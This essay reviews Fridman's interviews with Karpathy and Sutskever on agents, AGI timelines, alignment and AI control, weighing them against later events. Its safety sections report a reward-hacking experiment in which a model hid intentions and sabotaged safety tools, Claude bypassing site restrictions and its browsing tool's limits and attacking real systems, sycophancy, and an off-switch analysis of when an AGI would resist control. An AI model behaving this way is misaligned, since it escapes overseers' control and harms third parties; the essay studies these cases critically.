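Karpathy had learned how poorly reinforcement learning can work without a good starting point. At OpenAI he worked on World of Bits, which gave a neural network a keyboard and mouse and rewarded it for completing tasks such as making a booking on a web page. He dates this to "around 2015 or so", but the team's paper came out in 2017. He told Fridman that the network began with random weights, so it could not read and had no concept of a button or a booking. It therefore pressed keys and clicked at random.

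Suppose a booking takes ten correct actions in a row, and the network picks each one at random from 100 possibilities. Its chance of success is 1 in 100¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. At a million attempts a second, the first reward would take about three million years on average. Until then every attempt scores zero, so there is no signal for training the network to favour one action over another.

A network that starts as GPT has already learned from text what "submit" means and what usually happens when someone books a flight. If this knowledge gives it a 50% chance of choosing correctly at each step, it will complete about one booking in a thousand. Training can then make the successful actions more likely, and rewards soon become common.

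| Chance of the right action at each step | Chance of a complete booking | Attempts per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | about 165 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | about 3 |

Karpathy said in 2022 that it was time to try again to build AI systems that can use web pages, and that OpenAI and a start-up called Adept were interested. At the time, most such systems read a page's code. He expected them eventually to look at the screen as people do, but thought this was still impractical.

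It became practical within two years. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. That version completed about 15 per cent of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, while people complete about 72 per cent. By early 2026 the best models had reached that figure on a revised version of the benchmark. These agents all start from a language model, as Karpathy said they should. They can also take unintended actions on real websites.

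Karpathy now calls the whole period of training agents on games a "misstep" and counts his own project among the things people tried too early. This fits the evidence, but it is also a criticism of the kind of work Sutskever praised in 2020.

### Is text enough?

In 2022, Karpathy doubted that text alone would be enough for AGI. People rarely write down that things fall when you drop them, he said, because everyone already knows it. Fridman replied that a model might infer such facts to complete sentences correctly. Karpathy thought models would also need images and video, and he left open whether they would need to act in the physical world.

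Sutskever had told Fridman that a body would be very useful but not necessary, and he cited Helen Keller as someone who made up for missing senses. She is a weaker example than he suggests, because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old and afterwards learned language through touch, which requires a body. Her life shows that a mind can develop without sight or hearing for most of childhood, but it is little evidence about whether one can develop without a body.

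AI models' work in mathematics and programming in 2026 is better evidence for Sutskever's view, since these models don't have bodies, but it hasn't settled the question for physical skills.

Karpathy saw Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus as a hedge in case data from the internet turned out not to be enough. Millions of robots could gather experience in the world, which he said would take longer but was "much more certain". He favoured a human shape, as he favoured a keyboard and mouse, because people have designed buildings and machines for human bodies. Much of Autopilot's software carried over to Optimus.

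Karpathy expected Optimus to take a long time but saw no other company that could build humanoids at scale. But the Chinese company Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, while Tesla missed Elon Musk's target of 5,000. Humanoids still struggle with useful household work. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil forecasts that by next year AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

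Karpathy was more confident about self-driving. He wouldn't give Fridman a date because "no one has built autonomy", so there was no record to forecast from. But he called the problem tractable and said Tesla was on track. When he joined, the car could barely keep its lane on a highway, and the drive from Palo Alto to San Francisco needed three or four interventions.

Karpathy was right that driverless cars would work, but he overlooked Waymo, which had carried paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's cars use laser sensors and detailed maps as well as cameras, so their success doesn't show that Tesla's camera-based approach was right.

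### A decade of agents

Karpathy told Fridman that he was "fairly bullish" on AGI. He expected a slow transition through products, with programming assistants improving and people taking hard questions in mathematics and science to what he called oracles. That describes the following four years quite well.

Three years later, Karpathy told Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern, and said that the agents of 2025 weren't intelligent enough for such a job, were poor at using computers, and couldn't remember what someone had told them. He thought these problems were solvable, but based on his experience of 15 years of predictions, he estimated that they would take about ten years.

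Fridman had already asked Sutskever about long-term memory in 2020, and Sutskever replied that in some sense the weights already provide it. Karpathy calls what the weights hold a "hazy recollection" of the training text, and compares the text the model is currently processing to working memory. Patel quantified the difference. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per token of training text, but uses about 320 kilobytes for each token it is currently processing. A model may therefore use the details of a long document but retain none of them in the next conversation. Fridman had identified a real gap, and Sutskever's answer passed over it too quickly.

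Karpathy also thinks that models memorise too much. He would like to remove some of the facts and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems. Sutskever similarly said in 2020 that it would be nice if a model could select which data to learn from instead of having to memorise "all those random facts".

Karpathy's work on self-driving cars made him cautious about predicting dates. He told Patel that a demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time is only the first step, and that each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last. Long tasks need those extra nines. If a task requires 100 correct actions, an agent that gets 99 per cent of its actions right will complete it only 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right will complete it 90 per cent of the time.

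The interview drew strong reactions, including from the head of a trading company, who wrote that if it didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would (Fortune, 2025). This was an odd reading of Karpathy, who expected AGI within a decade. He called his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but he was still far more optimistic than most sceptics.

Some of the disagreement was about what "agent" means. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" a day before he heard the interview, and noticed that Karpathy meant something more demanding by the word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed that the slogan was premature, though he thought it could be defended for coding.

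Coding then moved faster than Karpathy had expected. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks at the end of 2025 he had gone from doing about 80 per cent of his programming by hand to leaving about 80 per cent of it to agents. In February he said that coding agents had basically only started working in December. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn his estimate that AGI is a decade away, even since joining Anthropic in May.

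In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that other forecasters, even AI experts, had also underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. This weakens Karpathy's appeal to experience, since earlier disappointments were a poor guide to 2026.

It doesn't show that every kind of work will follow coding. A program can test code, but it can't easily judge whether an employee handled a difficult customer well. Wiblin (2026) describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, including the staff, suppliers and paperwork. Wiblin counts the gap between tidy and messy work among the biggest open questions about AGI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds it plausible that messy work will hold AI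 back even after AI can automate its own research. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, later than Karpathy's. Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in the debate, expects superintelligence in 2027.

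## What did they say about the dangers of AI, and how did Fridman frame the outlook?

Fridman and Sutskever spoke a few months after OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, which it had at first held back for fear of misuse. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest version, with about 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever said that the field of AI was maturing. Its effects were large and growing, so he thought developers should consider them before a release, "maybe a little bit too soon, rather than a little bit too late". He thought it plausible, though not certain, that GPT-2 would make disinformation cheaper to produce. OpenAI published a small version first, which gave it time to see how people used it. People found many good uses, and he knew of no harmful ones. Other groups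 were also building similar models, so OpenAI had less to gain by waiting to release larger versions.

Fridman was right to notice the qualification "that we know of". Propagandists don't publish their methods, so the lack of known cases was weak evidence. The early stages of the release were still a fair test of the later ones, because a propagandist gained fairly little by waiting for the full model. In a survey that OpenAI reported with the final release, readers rated texts from the 355-million-weight model at 6.07 out of 10 for credibility and texts from the full model at 6.91. The harmful uses came later, with stronger models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models in covert campaigns, though none had reached many people.

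Fridman also worried that a race between developers would push them to stop sharing ideas. Sutskever answered that companies should gradually build trust, because "we're all in it together". OpenAI then became more closed. It kept GPT-3's weights to itself, and in 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training data. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much. He had expressed a similar view in a 2016 email, writing that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. AI companies have cooperated a little on safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, which Sutskever later called a first small step.

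### The board and the reset button

When Fridman asked what he would do with the first AGI, Sutskever described a world in which humanity is the board of a company and the AGI is its chief executive. Each country or city might have its own AGI, which would carry out what people voted for. The board could always dismiss it by pressing a reset button, which would return its weights to random numbers and erase everything it had learned.

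Fridman asked whether it would always be possible to press an AGI's reset button. Sutskever took this as a question about control in general, and said that people can definitely build AI systems that "will want to be controlled by their humans". That is different from saying that people could always press the button. A working reset button stops an AGI whatever it wants, but a capable AGI that didn't want to be controlled might prevent anyone from pressing it. Being able to build a system that wants to be controlled also doesn't mean that the first AGI will be one.

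He compared the wish to parents' wish to help their children. Parents don't find helping a burden, and he had "high conviction" that developers could give an AGI a similar drive to help humans flourish. But parents don't want their children to control them. A parent who cares about a three-year-old will take away the scissors even if the child objects. An AGI with a parent's feelings might overrule its board in the same way.

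*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, shows when a helpful machine has reason to accept human control. Suppose an AGI estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting people by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of harming them by 10. If it goes ahead, the expected benefit is 6 − 4 = 2. If it lets people decide, and they always judge correctly, the plan proceeds only when it is good, so the expected benefit is 6. An AGI that cares only about the benefit to people will therefore not disable its off switch.

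This changes if people judge wrongly with probability *p*. The expected benefit of letting them decide is then 6 − 10*p*, which falls below 2 once *p* is above 0.4. An AGI that thinks its board is wrong more than 40% of the time will prefer to act alone, and one far more capable than its board could easily come to think that. Sutskever's picture needs an AGI that is both driven to help and willing to accept control, since the first doesn't guarantee the second.

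Fridman also asked whether Sutskever could give up control of an AGI, as George Washington gave up the presidency. Sutskever said he would find it "trivial", and that being in that position sounded terrifying. There is some evidence that he meant it. In 2017, he and Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, objected to a company structure that could have given Elon Musk absolute control over AGI.

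Nearly four years after the interview, Sutskever voted with three other OpenAI directors to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering the removal for at least a year and had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. Within days of the removal, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reversed its decision. Sutskever signed it too and publicly regretted his part. Altman returned in less than a week, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

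The episode is consistent with his remark about giving up power, since he had less of it afterward, but it seriously weakens his picture of the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive, yet the dismissal did not last because the staff and the main investor wanted him back. People who depended on an AGI for their income or safety might similarly oppose a reset, even if the AGI did not resist.

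### A value function learned from people

Fridman then asked how anyone might align an AI system's values with human ones. Sutskever recast this as a reinforcement learning question about how to train a system whose reward is itself learned by a network. He suggested training one network to recognise how people judge different situations, then using it as the "base value function" of a more capable system. He offered this only as an example of what could work.

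OpenAI already had a version of this method. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, and in 2019 the company had applied the same idea to GPT-2. The version for chatbots works in three steps:

1. A person reads two answers to the same question and chooses the better one.
2. A network called a reward model gives each answer a score. The difference in scores sets the probability it assigns to the person's choice, and training raises that probability.
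3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

For answers A and B with scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). Suppose the reward model first scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5, which gives A a probability of 0.38. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.38, about 0.97. Backpropagation then raises A's score and lowers B's. When the scores reach 2.0 and 0.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20.

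Sutskever's example was a very good forecast of how companies would make language models useful. OpenAI used these steps in 2022 to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with comparisons from about 40 contractors. A reward model with 6 billion weights helped train a language model with 175 billion, so a smaller model guided a stronger one, much as he had proposed. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

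It was less good as a plan for AGI. Sutskever wanted the judge to be as objective as possible, but a reward model is trained on what people choose, and people like flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. Giving weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training had contributed to the problem.

Further training can also make the problem worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2022 that as a system trains against a reward model, its score keeps rising, but its quality by a more reliable standard rises at first and then falls. The system finds answers that the reward model overrates. A more capable system will probably be better at finding them, which is a serious difficulty for a proposal that relies on a learned judge to control such a system.

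### Checking what a system wants

Sutskever told Fridman how developers might train an AGI to want people to control it, but gave no way to verify that they had succeeded. One AGI might have this wish, while another might act as if it did because that earns high scores. If they behaved identically in training, even a perfect judge of behaviour would reward them equally, so nothing in the method favours the first.

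An Anthropic experiment from 2025 shows how this can go wrong. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, without being trained or told to. Ordinary training on human preferences then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The experiment shows that a model can behave well in the situations people score and still behave badly elsewhere. Because the researchers had set up conditions that encouraged cheating, it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training.

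Sutskever took up the problem in July 2023, when he and Jan Leike started OpenAI's Superalignment team. They gave themselves four years to learn how to control systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher and to test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models. They therefore treated verification as a research problem, which Sutskever had not done in his answer to Fridman.

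The team's best-known experiment resembles his 2020 proposal. The researchers had a model at about GPT-2's level label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model, and with an adjustment that let it keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with a label, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The method worked far less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does. On that task, the stronger model usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what it could have achieved with correct labels. The experiment measured whether answers were right, so it could not show why a model gave them.

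OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". A month later Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only product would be a safe superintelligence. He said this focus would keep it away from commercial pressure. In its founding statement, the company promised that safety would always stay ahead of capabilities, but it did not explain how to measure either.

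By November 2025 he had changed the goal, telling Dwarkesh Patel that he wanted an AI that cares about sentient life. He argued that this might be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too and might understand others through the same circuits it uses to understand itself. He admitted that AIs might eventually be most of the sentient beings, and humans a small minority. He also thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, and he put more weight than before on releasing AI gradually so that people could see what it does.

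These remarks come closer to answering the objection in one respect, because they identify what a test would have to look for. Sutskever described several alignment problems as unreliable generalisation, where a system learns a value in training but fails to apply it properly elsewhere. But an AI that cares about sentient life is further from one that wants people to control it, and he did not say how anyone would tell whether an AI really cared or was only imitating care.

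### Bots, companions and tools

Karpathy's concerns were more immediate. Fridman asked him about language-model bots that can use websites, and pointed out that they should be able to tick the "I'm not a robot" box. Karpathy expected an arms race in which detection would improve along with the bots. He called 2022 roughly the worst time, because bots had suddenly become capable and society had not yet built its defences.

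The problem of bots passing as people later got worse. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for about four months in 2024 and 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and the forum's users learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it. In July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent ticked one of the human-verification boxes Fridman had mentioned.

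As a defence, Karpathy proposed that people digitally sign what they write and have some proof of personhood. A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved a message, but the holder can sign a machine's text as easily as their own. Proof of personhood adds a limit of one key per human. World, a company Altman co-founded, does this by scanning people's irises. Fridman objected that such proofs would be easy to fake because bots cost almost nothing. The limit would make faking more expensive, since each fake account would need another person's cooperation, but it could not stop people from renting out their keys.

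Karpathy was more accurate about emotional attachment. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Karpathy thought Lemoine hadn't tested it hard enough, but called the case a "canary in a coal mine" and expected many more people to react as Lemoine had. The internet contains a lot of writing about love and friendship, so models learn to produce it well. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's some 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

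Fridman worried about systems that learn to create drama because it holds attention. Karpathy replied that language models were not "goal-seeking agents that want to do something". He said they had no long-term memory or long-term goals, and remained tools that people could prompt as they liked. Fridman answered that a short-term goal can have long-term effects; for example, a bot told only to get a reply from a celebrity might discover that insults work best. Karpathy agreed that someone could prompt a model that way, and predicted that models would soon have calculators, search engines and the ability to operate the internet.

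Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, during tests and internal work, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

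Anthropic considers four earlier incidents more severe. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models then broke into other organisations' systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic points out that the models never departed from their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop.

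Karpathy's description is still right in a narrow sense, because none of these cases required a model to have long-term goals of its own. But he had offered it as a reason to worry less, and on that point Fridman had the better argument. Claude bypassed a restriction while doing an ordinary task, and people who use a tool usually expect to choose the method themselves.

### Fridman's framing

Fridman asked Karpathy whether Skynet, the hostile military AI in *Terminator 2*, was possible, and Karpathy said yes. He worried about AI in war and found it troubling that "even humans are not aligned". Fridman took comfort in people having built nuclear weapons and learned not to use them. Karpathy was less sure, and said nuclear war was probably his main concern for humanity. He said AGI could be slightly worse, because its good outcomes would attract everyone while the bad ones were only the flip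 of a minus sign away.

OpenAI had already made that mistake on a small scale. During its 2019 work on GPT-2, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. Contractors had rated sexually explicit text very low, so by morning the model was producing little else. The error did no further damage because the model could only write text.

Listeners could easily miss this conversation because the outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast site lists it under the chapter "Movies". The episode opens instead with a clip in which Karpathy calls "synthetic intelligences" the next stage of development and says he suspects they will solve the universe as if it were a puzzle. In the full passage, he also describes humans as a "biological bootloader" for AI. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. The idea could be alarming,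 but Fridman found the discussion "hilarious" and asked what message the universe's creator might have left.

When Sutskever said in 2020 that it was unwise to bet against deep learning, Fridman replied that he had stopped doing so because neural networks "continue to surprise us". He compared calling a model unintelligent to treating any group of creatures as "the other", which makes doubt about a machine sound like prejudice. He asked both guests for the most beautiful or surprising idea in the field, but asked neither for the most worrying one. Sutskever chose the fact that deep learning works at all, and Karpathy chose the transformer.

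The time he gave to safety can be estimated from the transcripts and from the outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast site.

| Passage | Episode | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release and trust | 94 | 4.8 |
| Power and control over AGI | 94 | 4.8 |
| Methods of alignment | 94 | 1.3 |
| Bots | 333 | 6.3 |
| LaMDA, drama and tools | 333 | 5.0 |
| War, nuclear weapons and AGI | 333 | 4.0 |

That makes about 11 of the 97 minutes with Sutskever and 15 of the 213 with Karpathy, who spent 22 minutes on aliens and the universe. Even in that short time, Fridman's questions about power and the reset button produced some of the most revealing answers in either interview. The bigger problem is that he often stopped one question too early. After Sutskever described the learned value function, Fridman went straight on to the meaning of life, when asking "How would you know it had worked?" would have exposed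 the gap.

Critics often say Fridman is too easy on powerful guests, and Julia Black's 2023 profile for Insider presented his podcast as a safe space for the tech elite. His defenders can reply that guests speculate more freely with a friendly host. Sutskever might not have offered his picture of humanity as a board to a more adversarial interviewer. Fridman has also given plenty of time to people who fear AI, including Stuart Russell in 2018 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spoke for more than three hours in 2023. Regular listeners would have heard a much darker case than these two episodes contain.

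In the Karpathy episode, it is almost certainly Fridman who says, "I'm not afraid of AGI. I'm excited about it." In June 2025, he told Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that he put the chance of AI destroying human civilisation at about 10 per cent.
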